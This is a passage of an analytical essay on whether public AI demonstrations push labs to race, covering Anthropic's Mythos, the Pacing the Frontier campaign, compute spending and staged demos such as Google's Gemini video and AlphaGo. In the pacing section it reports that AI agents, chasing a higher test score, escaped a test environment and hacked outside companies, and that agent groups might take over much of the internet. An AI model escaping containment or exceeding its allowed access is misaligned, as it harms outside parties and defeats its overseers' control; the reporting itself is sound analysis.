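If a lab announces that its model is too dangerous to release, it also tells customers and investors that the model is very powerful. Some researchers dismissed OpenAI's policy on GPT-2 as a publicity stunt in 2019, MIT Technology Review reported. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's dangers also read as a positioning statement for his company. The Mythos announcement had commercial content too. Anthropic said the model had the highest scores yet on a variety of coding tasks, and listed the prices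 participants would pay once their credits ran out.

The usual reply is that the capability was real. Developers repaired the flaws Anthropic described, which they probably wouldn't have done if the flaws didn't exist. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to defeat the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

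Early praise from commentators is weaker evidence. Willison wrote on the day of the announcement, and Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called it a consequential breakthrough the next day. Both were outside Anthropic, but their articles drew on the company's account of what it had found. The launch partners used the model themselves, though Anthropic had chosen them and was giving them credits.

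The outside tests are strong evidence against the charge that Anthropic invented the danger. They don't show that it had no commercial motive, because a true warning can also be excellent marketing. But its motive may affect racing less than how rivals respond. If the publicity convinces them that dangerous abilities attract customers, they will want to demonstrate their own, even if Anthropic was sincere.

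### The campaign to pace the frontier

By the summer of 2026, leaders of frontier labs were asking for ways to slow down. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

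A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at first and more than 1,200 within days. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Since competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to create the means of pacing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

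The campaign had support from lab leaders as well as staff. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) collected the objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said that the labs' leaders "could just stop". Other critics suspected established companies of trying to keep newcomers out.

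In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about the race, and Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees had confirmed some of what he said. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had become much better at helping to build its successors, and because he had seen in the Hugging Face incident how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

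Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators checking that they do, rather than stopping training. He proposes that each lab give evaluators access similar to an employee's, and that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

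Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set the terms. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and if every lab slows down by the same amount, the leader stays ahead. Amodei himself says an advantage of coordination is that labs could work on safety without giving up their commercial position. Karpf also notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Their approval slightly weakens the objection, since their companies had more reason to want a chance to catch up, though approving of an essay didn't commit them to anything.

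In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei defends Anthropic's lead as a way to start a "race to the top", in which labs compete on safety. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If so, competition for prestige can improve safety. The evidence is his own account, and he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". That concession is more persuasive than his claims about the benefits because it is awkward for the head of a leading lab to make.

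These events support the argument about restraint less directly than they seem to. Mythos Preview was a planned demonstration, but the Hugging Face attack was an accident that OpenAI disclosed. Amodei's other reason, how fast AI was improving itself, came partly from what he could see inside his own company. Perhaps accidents and private evidence persuade labs to slow down, while planned demonstrations mostly persuade people outside the labs.

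### Where the predictions differ

This view predicts that rivals will respond to an alarming demonstration by holding back a comparable model, restricting who can use it, or testing it for longer, while the racing view predicts that they will release it sooner and test it less. A new funding round would not show which view is right, because investors may fund a dangerous capability as readily as a useful one.

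The two views also imply different government responses. If demonstrations mainly feed a race, we would expect officials to remove obstacles for their own labs, and the Trump administration did praise deregulation after DeepSeek's R1. If demonstrations mainly inform, we would expect officials to add checks, as the same administration did after Mythos. R1 looked like a foreign competitor catching up, while Mythos looked like a hazard to American banks and hospitals, so the lesson people draw may depend on the kind of ability they see. But much else changed between the two events, including how capable the models were.

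If the argument about faults is right, outsiders should find problems in an early or restricted version, and the lab should fix them before it releases a stronger one. It would be strong evidence against the whole view if a lab demonstrated a dangerous ability and warned about it, and its rivals then rushed to release the same ability with weaker safeguards.

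## The view that money, computing power and state rivalry set the pace

A third view is that labs would behave much the same if they stopped showing their models to the public, whereas both earlier views assume they would behave differently. Labs build better models because customers pay for them, because companies have already ordered the chips, and because governments want to stay ahead of other governments. On this view, demonstrations are a by-product, and cancelling them would do little to slow AI.

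### Revenue

A lab with large sales needs public demonstrations less than the founder in Jerusalem did, since he had few customers for his fall detector. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's securities filing that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. A firm that has used Claude to write software for six months knows far more about it than it could learn from a launch video, and will probably renew or cancel based on that experience.

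Labs also compete for sales in ways that have little to do with publicity. Anthropic said that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Cheap and capable Chinese models were pushing American labs to lower their prices, according to AFP's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026). A lab that loses revenue this way has a reason to build a better or cheaper model even if its staff ignore rivals' launches.

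Even with sales of $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic still depended on investors. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, and attributed the loss mainly to the cost of computing power bought on short contracts. It still made a profit if stock-based pay and some charitable charges are left out. The filing was a prospectus for selling shares to the public, so investors' opinion of the company still mattered a great deal. Large sales may reduce a lab's need for demonstrations, but Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and launched Fable 5 during the spring, while its sales were growing even faster.

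### Chips and data centres ordered years ahead

The argument from commitments is stronger. Training and running frontier models takes enormous numbers of chips, which companies order long before they can use them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the four technology companies with the highest capital spending, which is money put into long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. These companies use some of their computing capacity for their own models and rent out much of the rest, including to Anthropic and OpenAI. Their spending plans for 2026 changed over the year as follows, in billions of dollars.

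| Company | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Much of the spending after 2026 is already committed too. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Meta will start paying rent on a data centre in Texas in 2028 and on one in Louisiana in 2029. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments for computing power.

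Compared with sums like these, a rival's launch looks unimportant. A lab can respond to an impressive demonstration by bringing forward its own launch, but it can't add a new data centre within days. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

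Patel (2026), a podcast interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, connects the arguments from revenue and commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI earn more from each unit of computing power than other buyers can, so they can outbid everyone else for it. Interviewer and guest both expect the two companies to control most of the world's usable supply within a few years. If they are right, the companies can spend their income on chips that bring in more income, with no obvious need for public demonstrations.

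Still, the plans were less fixed than the argument requires. The four companies added at least $60 billion to their 2026 spending between January and July of that year. Anthropic's operating loss also shows that a lab can get more computing power quickly if it will pay for it, since short contracts cost the company significantly more than long ones. Orders placed years ago limit how much computing power exists, but executives can still decide quickly how to use it, for example by moving chips from serving customers to research.

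### Governments

Governments give labs reasons to hurry that don't depend on any particular launch. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It did so almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so that launch cannot have caused the policy. It has revised the rules several times since.

American export controls on advanced chips have probably slowed Chinese labs in one way while pushing them to work harder on efficiency. Both effects would exist even if no lab ever published a benchmark score. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls.

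China's government has had its own AI targets since at least 2017, when it published a plan for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about use, and aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A lab can help meet those adoption targets with a cheap, unremarkable model that works in factories.

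However, state rivalry may be partly an effect of demonstrations. The Chinese government published its 2017 plan less than two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked Go player, in Wuzhen, China. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". Officials must have been drafting the plan before the match, and a country with China's ambitions would surely have had an AI policy anyway, but a demonstration may have made the policy larger or more urgent.

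### Better methods and unreleased models

Capabilities at Anthropic have grown faster than the computing power used to train its models, which suggests that computing power alone does not set the pace. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) gives the view of the company's chief science officer that recent gains have come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. Outsiders had generally guessed higher, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

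Part of Kaplan's evidence is about pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The difference in scores came mostly from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them, about 0.876, but scored only 137.

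Anthropic is arguing with OpenAI about how to limit training, so it has an interest in how people read these numbers, but outside estimates point the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests. It estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer could reach the same ability a year later with about a sixth of the computing power. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a rougher guess that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress.

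This doesn't make the chips unimportant, because researchers need them to find out which ideas work. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for the relationship:

software progress ∝ (research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research computing power)<sup>0.45</sup>

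METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates that AI itself caused 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Suppose AI assistants double a lab's effective research labour. By his reasoning, progress becomes 2<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 1.46, times as fast if computing power stays the same, and twice as fast if the lab doubles its computing power as well. The exponents are assumptions, but he says his conclusion doesn't depend on that exact formula.

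Methods are also what labs are least willing to show. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic doesn't seem to worry about this when it announces what its models can do, which suggests that rivals learn much less from a demonstration.

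Labs also keep their best models to themselves for a while. The lowest loss on Anthropic's published curve belongs to an unreleased system that the company uses internally, and OpenAI's curve also includes an internal model. When the public sees a new ability, the lab that built it may already be working with something better. Its researchers base their next goals on the internal model, so the demonstration comes too late to influence them.

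That argument is stronger for the lab giving the demonstration than for its rivals. A competitor can learn from a demonstration that a line of research is worth trying, even without technical detail. OpenAI showed o1 in September 2024 and kept most of its training methods secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which also learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek may already have been pursuing the idea. But if methods matter more than chips, knowing which method works is valuable, and demonstrations can matter more under Kaplan's account than under the argument from data centres.

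### Companies that say others may lead

Public rank does not seem to drive every large technology company. In 2026 the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon, two of the richest, both said publicly that they were comfortable with other companies leading the frontier, according to Siegler. He thinks both companies want to be the business that directs each customer to a suitable model, whoever made it. Amazon's AI chief, Peter DeSantis, said that its models "haven't been at the frontier" (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*).

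Revenue at Amazon's cloud business rose 37 per cent in a year. *亚马逊亮眼业绩背后* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, attributes the rise mainly to running models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Because Amazon rents computing power to several of the leading labs, it can earn money whichever one tops the leaderboard.

Siegler is sceptical of the remarks, with good reason. Both companies own large stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company that is behind can easily say that the lead doesn't matter. Both were also still trying to catch up. DeSantis hoped to close the gap within a year. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July Amazon began winding down most of its Nova models to concentrate on a single frontier model, which it planned to have ready for re:Invent, its annual conference. So although Amazon had decided it could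 do without the lead, it still planned to try for it at a public event. The remarks are decent evidence that a firm with another source of income can tolerate a low rank for a time, but poor evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI, whose main business is selling their own models.

### Where investors' expectations come from

Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Nobody would sign such contracts without expecting sales to grow a great deal, and few would lend to or invest in a company that did without expecting the same. The four big spenders are richer, but their combined free cash flow (the money left after running costs and capital spending) was about $62 billion over the 12 months to September, 70 per cent less than a year earlier.

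The spending therefore rests on beliefs about what AI will be able to do, and demonstrations may help form those beliefs. Chittum writes that Wall Street began paying close attention to returns on AI after ChatGPT's success in 2022. If she is right, a public release helped start the investment that this view treats as the real cause. Comparing two labs with equal budgets, one that gives many demonstrations and one that gives few, would then miss part of the effect, because earlier demonstrations might have made both budgets so large.

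By late 2026 investors seemed to care more about financial results than demonstrations. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 per cent in a day in October after its earnings and revenue missed forecasts, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's fell by about 7 per cent after a similar miss, while Microsoft's rose by about 4 per cent on better results. Demonstrations may have mattered most when AI companies had little revenue to report, and may matter less now that investors can check their sales.

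### Whether labs slow down when nobody is showing anything

The third view and the racing view lead to different predictions about months when no rival demonstrates anything. If money, chips and governments set the pace, labs should keep developing models at the same speed through those months. If demonstrations push labs, development should speed up after a rival's demonstration and slow down when there are none.

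Siegler wrote that the frontier seemed almost to have paused in August 2026, with OpenAI and Anthropic holding models back. In the quarter that included this lull, capital spending by the four big companies rose 22 per cent from the previous quarter, to a record of more than $210 billion. This supports the third view only weakly, because the companies had ordered most of what they were paying for long before. The lull also came partly from security incidents, so it can't show what labs do when rivals simply stay quiet.

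Data from inside the labs would be more useful. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that a logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so that demonstration can't have started the change. But many other demonstrations came before February, and the data are dated by model release, which comes months after the decisions that produced a model.

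Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is harder to fit into the third view. At the end of November the company said it had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. It had some $895 billion in commitments outstanding at the time. Six weeks is short compared with contracts that run for years, but a company's leaders evidently keep some control over its speed despite obligations to creditors and suppliers.

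A proper test would need the dates on which labs started training runs and the share of computing power they gave to research, before and after their rivals' demonstrations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power, but other labs would have to publish the same figures regularly. Even then, a steady pace could mean either that labs ignore one another's demonstrations or that they expect the next one so confidently that they hurry all the time. Telling these apart would require a period in which labs had good reason to believe that no rival was about to show anything.

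## How much a demonstration proves

All three views depend on what people conclude from a demonstration. If a demonstration makes a model look more capable than it is, rivals may hurry to match an ability the model doesn't have, and officials may prepare for the wrong danger. Even if money and computing power determine how fast labs advance, demonstrations may shape what investors expect. Some critics think AI demonstrations mainly mislead.

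### Intelligence as a performance

Hong (2024) argues in *Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI* that people infer how a machine produced something from the result. If a chatbot writes a moving poem, they suppose it has something like a poet's skill or feelings. Hong calls this misrecognition, and considers it strategic because technology companies and their investors profit from it. A public argument about whether a machine is really intelligent makes the machine seem important whichever side wins, and leaves less time for asking who will gain from it and who will lose.

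Hong traces the habit to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test. A questioner converses with a person and a computer, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. Turing offered this game in place of the question of whether machines can think, which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Its conditions suited a show better than a measurement. The questioner would be an average person with no special knowledge of such machines, and would have five minutes. Turing suggested that the computer should wait about 30 seconds before answering a sum. People later treated the game as a real test of intelligence, and an annual competition, the Loebner Prize, staged versions of it for three decades.

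According to Hong, art competitions, exam results and product launches have continued the tradition. Each makes "intelligence" mean whatever the newest machine can do in front of an audience, and the machine's makers can then claim to have achieved it. For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. An independent evaluation found that the company had not explained how it calculated the percentile and seemed to have used a skewed set of human scores. This criticism concerns the comparison with human candidates, which is probably what made the result news.

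Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, looks for the origins of AI hype among researchers. She defines it as claims about performance, stories about capabilities or descriptions of systems that lack solid empirical or theoretical support. Empirical support is solid when the experiment is reproducible, the result holds outside the original setting, and the wording is exact. Researchers whose model does well on a multiple-choice test should report that result, not that the model understands language.

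Several of the causes Thais identifies involve no dishonesty. Researchers test systems in controlled conditions, so a program that reads one hospital's scans well may fail at another hospital. A benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. For example, the language model BERT did well on a test of reasoning about arguments by exploiting statistical cues in the questions. Funders expect quick returns, which rewards researchers who exaggerate how fast and original their work is. Some companies do cheat, as the Chinese firm Baidu did on an image-recognition benchmark.

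Hong and Thais also doubted the technology itself, but later results have undermined those doubts. Hong cited researchers who saw no direct route from language models to general intelligence, and Thais thought that claims about the models' reasoning had little scientific support. AI systems have since found flaws that had survived for decades in widely used software, and have proved hard theorems. An official who had ignored every demonstration since 2024 would have been badly unprepared. The critics' account of how audiences misread demonstrations is still useful, though, because a demonstration can mislead people even about a system whose abilities are real. Hong's claim that public tests mainly serve the companies is harder to assess. A company can gain from a success and also from a warning that its product is dangerous, so almost any outcome would fit the claim.

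### Choosing the task and helping the system

The choice of task can determine an audience's impression of a system. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports how six frontier models did on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the tangled loops in a picture. The three people who tried the puzzles solved 96.1 per cent on average. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine of the 85 and got none right in 11 of the 17 types of puzzle. Claude Fable 5, which was near the top of leaderboards for reasoning and coding, solved three. In July 2026, without cheating, a lab could have impressed an audience by having Fable 5 write software, and a critic could have made the same model look incapable by asking it to count loops in a picture. The GPT-6 models came out later, so these scores no longer describe the best systems.

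Audiences also find it hard to see how much people have helped a machine perform. In the eighteenth century, the inventor Jacques de Vaucanson showed Parisians a mechanical duck that seemed to eat and excrete. It almost certainly contained ready-made droppings, but Hong notes that well into the nineteenth century commentators often assumed it had something like a mechanical intestine.

Robotics researchers sometimes use the same trick openly or admit it afterwards. In *Helping or watching it happen*, people played a turn-taking game against a humanoid robot called Epi. A researcher chose each of the robot's movements from a set of recordings and tried to make every match last as long as possible. Participants could easily have taken this for the robot's own style of play. The researchers explained the arrangement after the game, but the audience at a product launch may never get such an explanation.

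People can also help a system by how they word a request. With a hint or a worked example, the system may complete a task it would otherwise fail, and someone who sees only the answer will give the system all the credit.

### Google's Gemini video

Google combined this kind of help with editing in "Hands-on with Gemini", a video it released in December 2023 with its new Gemini model. A presenter draws pictures, moves objects around and chats, and Gemini seems to watch, listen and reply at once. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google's staff had given the model still images from the footage and typed prompts, not video or voice. The voice in the video is someone reading those prompts aloud.

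| Scene | What the video seems to show | What Google's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | Gemini works out what the duck is made of after the presenter squeezes it and mentions the squeak | Showed a still image and typed that the duck squeaks when squeezed |
| Cups and ball | Gemini follows a ball hidden under moving cups | Told the model where the ball started and showed it still images representing the swaps |
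| World map | Gemini invents a game of guessing countries | Typed the rules and gave examples of a wrong and a right guess |

Google published its own explanation at the same time, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), which sets out some of the prompts. For the cup trick, the staff wrote the position of the ball in words, such as "empty, empty, ball". They showed the model two swaps with the correct results and then asked it about a third. Chen, a creative director at Google, says the model sometimes got this wrong, including when two empty cups were swapped, but the video shows only a success.

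The video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout", and its description said that Google had reduced delays and shortened the model's answers. The law firm Kelley Drye points out that viewers had to click "more" to see the description and the link to Chen's post. Neither the opening words nor the description mentioned that the model had worked from still images and typed text.

Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video at a conference as "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real. Even if they were, that doesn't answer the complaint. Viewers had inferred that Gemini could follow live speech and moving pictures, and the prompts and responses gave them no grounds to think so.

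The National Advertising Division, an American body that reviews advertising, opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded and how fast. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) records that Google agreed to remove the video, by then nine months old, from search results, and that the division did not rule on the merits.

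Anyone at a rival lab who read Chen's post would have learned that Gemini did much the same things as OpenAI's GPT-4, as the BBC also concluded. Someone who saw only the video might have thought that Google had leapt ahead. So if a misleading video makes rivals hurry, the pressure probably comes from customers and investors.

### AlphaGo in Seoul

Google's AI company DeepMind had much less control over AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. The games were broadcast live, nobody knew who would win, and Lee was trying hard to beat AlphaGo. Eckel and colleagues call the match an AI demonstration "wrapped as a competition" and ask what it showed.

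AlphaGo won four games to one. If the two sides had been equal, it would still have won at least four of the five games about 19 per cent of the time (6 of the 32 equally likely sequences of results). The match was good but not overwhelming evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player. Much stronger evidence came later, with less ceremony, when a newer version, playing as Master, won all 60 of its anonymous online games against professionals (Minocher 2024, *The technological drama of AI*).

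People remember the Seoul match best for a single move, the 37th of the second game. Sormani (2023), in *Interfacing AlphaGo*, used video of the broadcast to study how this move came to look like a sign of superhuman intelligence. A DeepMind programmer, Aja Huang, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. An "ooh" from the commentary started a long discussion among the experts about what the move meant. Most viewers knew too little about Go to see that the move was special and had to learn it from the commentators. Sormani argues that journalists who wrote about AlphaGo's "superhuman intelligence" depended on this human work and left it out of their stories.

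Surprise is also a poor measure of quality. The American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* describes a scene in the documentary *AlphaGo* in which DeepMind's team says the program had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play move 37. That makes the move unusual, but a terrible move could be just as unusual. *Just what are we doing when we're describing AI* (Mair, Brooker and colleagues, 2021) examines people's later commentary on the move. Even the timing of Lee's smoking break changed in the retelling. He went out before move 37, but according to Minocher, other studies wrongly put the break after it, which makes it look as though the move drove him from the room.

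The film added staging of its own. Sormani (2022), in *Remaking Intelligence*, analyses a scene in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, shows an audience in Oxford a program learning Breakout, an old Atari game in which the player knocks down bricks with a ball. Hassabis says that after 300 games the program was about as good as any human. It then found the best strategy, digging a tunnel through the bricks. The film leads up to this with his childhood love of games, cuts to an attentive listener and includes the audience's laughter, so that people at home can share the audience's favourable response. Hassabis ends by discussing the potential for general AI.

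The program did learn to dig the tunnel, and DeepMind had already published its work on such games in the journal *Nature*. But the scene doesn't test whether skill at Breakout leads to general AI. Sormani's close study of this one scene explains how the film makes that conclusion feel natural, though it can't show how many viewers reached it.

### How Go players judged the program

Minocher studied an audience that knew Go well. He read 837 posts about AlphaGo written on an online Go forum between 2016 and 2020, along with American Go Association newsletters and DeepMind's publications.

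In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in private games the previous October. *Nature*, which published the research, ran an editorial saying that such a machine "becomes an oracle" and that people who couldn't check its reasoning would have to take it on faith. Go players were calmer, because they thought beating Fan Hui didn't prove mastery, and many doubted the program could beat Lee Sedol.

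The players had judged the evidence correctly. DeepMind's paper showed that AlphaGo was still well below Lee's level. But between the two matches DeepMind trained AlphaGo on professional games and changed its hardware, and in March AlphaGo won. People can be right that a demonstration proves little and still underestimate the next one. This matters more to a rival lab than to a forum user, because the lab must plan for what its competitor will have in six months.

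After the Seoul match, the Korean Go association gave AlphaGo an honorary ninth dan, the highest rank. By then professionals had analysed its games in detail, and Minocher treats the award as a response to evidence rather than an act of faith. Players on the forum had hoped the program would help amateurs review their games and provide practice problems, but had not expected it to reveal the perfect way to play.

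DeepMind did not let players use AlphaGo, so they developed an alternative called LeelaZero, which let them try a strong program for themselves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human players choose the same moves as the AI. A program of this type became public that year. The timing suggests that access changed how people play more than watching the match did, although the two came only about a year apart. Minocher's forum was mostly North American, so it tells us less about players in Korea, China and Japan, where most professionals live.

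### Retries and missing failures

Go players could study every game of the Seoul match, including the one AlphaGo lost, but many AI demonstrations show a single success and omit the number of earlier attempts.

If a system succeeds 30 per cent of the time and a lab films ten independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97 per cent. A lab that publishes only the best try will almost always have a success to show. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.3<sup>10</sup>, or about six in a million.

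In general, a system that succeeds with probability *p* will succeed at least once in *n* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and every time with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For ten tries, this gives:

| Success on one try | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

Someone who sees only the best of ten tries can hardly tell these systems apart, though no business would treat them as equals.

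The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success. A system might instead solve three puzzles out of ten every time and the other seven never. Its average would still be 30 per cent, but retrying the seven would not help. Most real systems probably fall between these two cases, so it helps to report both how many puzzles a system solves at least once and how many it solves every time. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about many cultures, reports both measures, using up to 32 answers to each question.

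A model's best result is sometimes the right one to look at. An attacker trying to break into a network can ignore failed attempts, so a warning about what attackers could do may reasonably rest on a model's best performance. But failures matter when a hospital lets a model update patients' records. If a lab says that its model can replace an employee, the buyer needs to know how well the model usually performs.

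Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this difference using questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

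The five best of the 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variations, their average fell to about 86 per cent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 92.4 per cent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the most generous and strictest scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so even a very unreliable model can look almost perfect if people count only its successes.

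Much of the drop for the best models is expected from repetition. A model that gets each question right 97 per cent of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, will get four in a row right about 89 per cent of the time. But the mistakes also had a pattern. Kelly and colleagues found that 73 per cent of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than with text.

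The exam is also partly staged, in this case to favour failure. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted questions with "shock value", where a mistake by a frontier model would look absurd. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. As Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, none of Google's models came top, so the scores are not an obvious advertisement for the company either.

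### Proofs that a computer can check

Retries and editing matter much less when the result is a mathematical proof that software has checked. Kelly and colleagues mention OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians can write such proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the proof passes, the theorem is true, no matter how many attempts failed or what a launch video left out. Hong's objection that people mistake a machine's output for evidence of thought is also much weaker here, because the proof is valuable whether or not the machine understood it.

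Someone still has to check that the theorem in the computer file is the one in the press release. Specialists can do this without trusting the lab, and it is usually much easier than following the whole proof.

A lab chooses which results to show. Suppose one lab tries 20 open problems and solves ten, while another tries 2,000 problems of similar difficulty and also solves ten. Both can announce ten correct proofs, although the first lab's system succeeds half the time and the second's once in 200 attempts. A competitor who sees only the proofs can't tell which system it is competing with. It could if each lab had published its list of problems before starting.

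## Whether demonstrations bring in money

On the racing view, an impressive demonstration should help a lab raise more money or get better terms. This is hard to test because nobody can see what the same lab would have raised without one. The Georgetown–IBM translation demonstration of 1954 is a useful early case because a committee later published an itemized list of the US government's grants for machine translation research.

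### The translation machine of 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards and fed them into an IBM 701 computer. Within seconds a printer produced English translations, including "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) credits the idea to Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had organised the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. Dostert attended the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic, but left convinced that the field needed a practical experiment. He persuaded IBM's Thomas J. Watson, whom he knew, to collaborate.

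The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, each a word stem or ending with at most two English equivalents. One rule swapped two words, four chose between English equivalents based on a neighbouring word or ending, and the sixth copied out the first equivalent.

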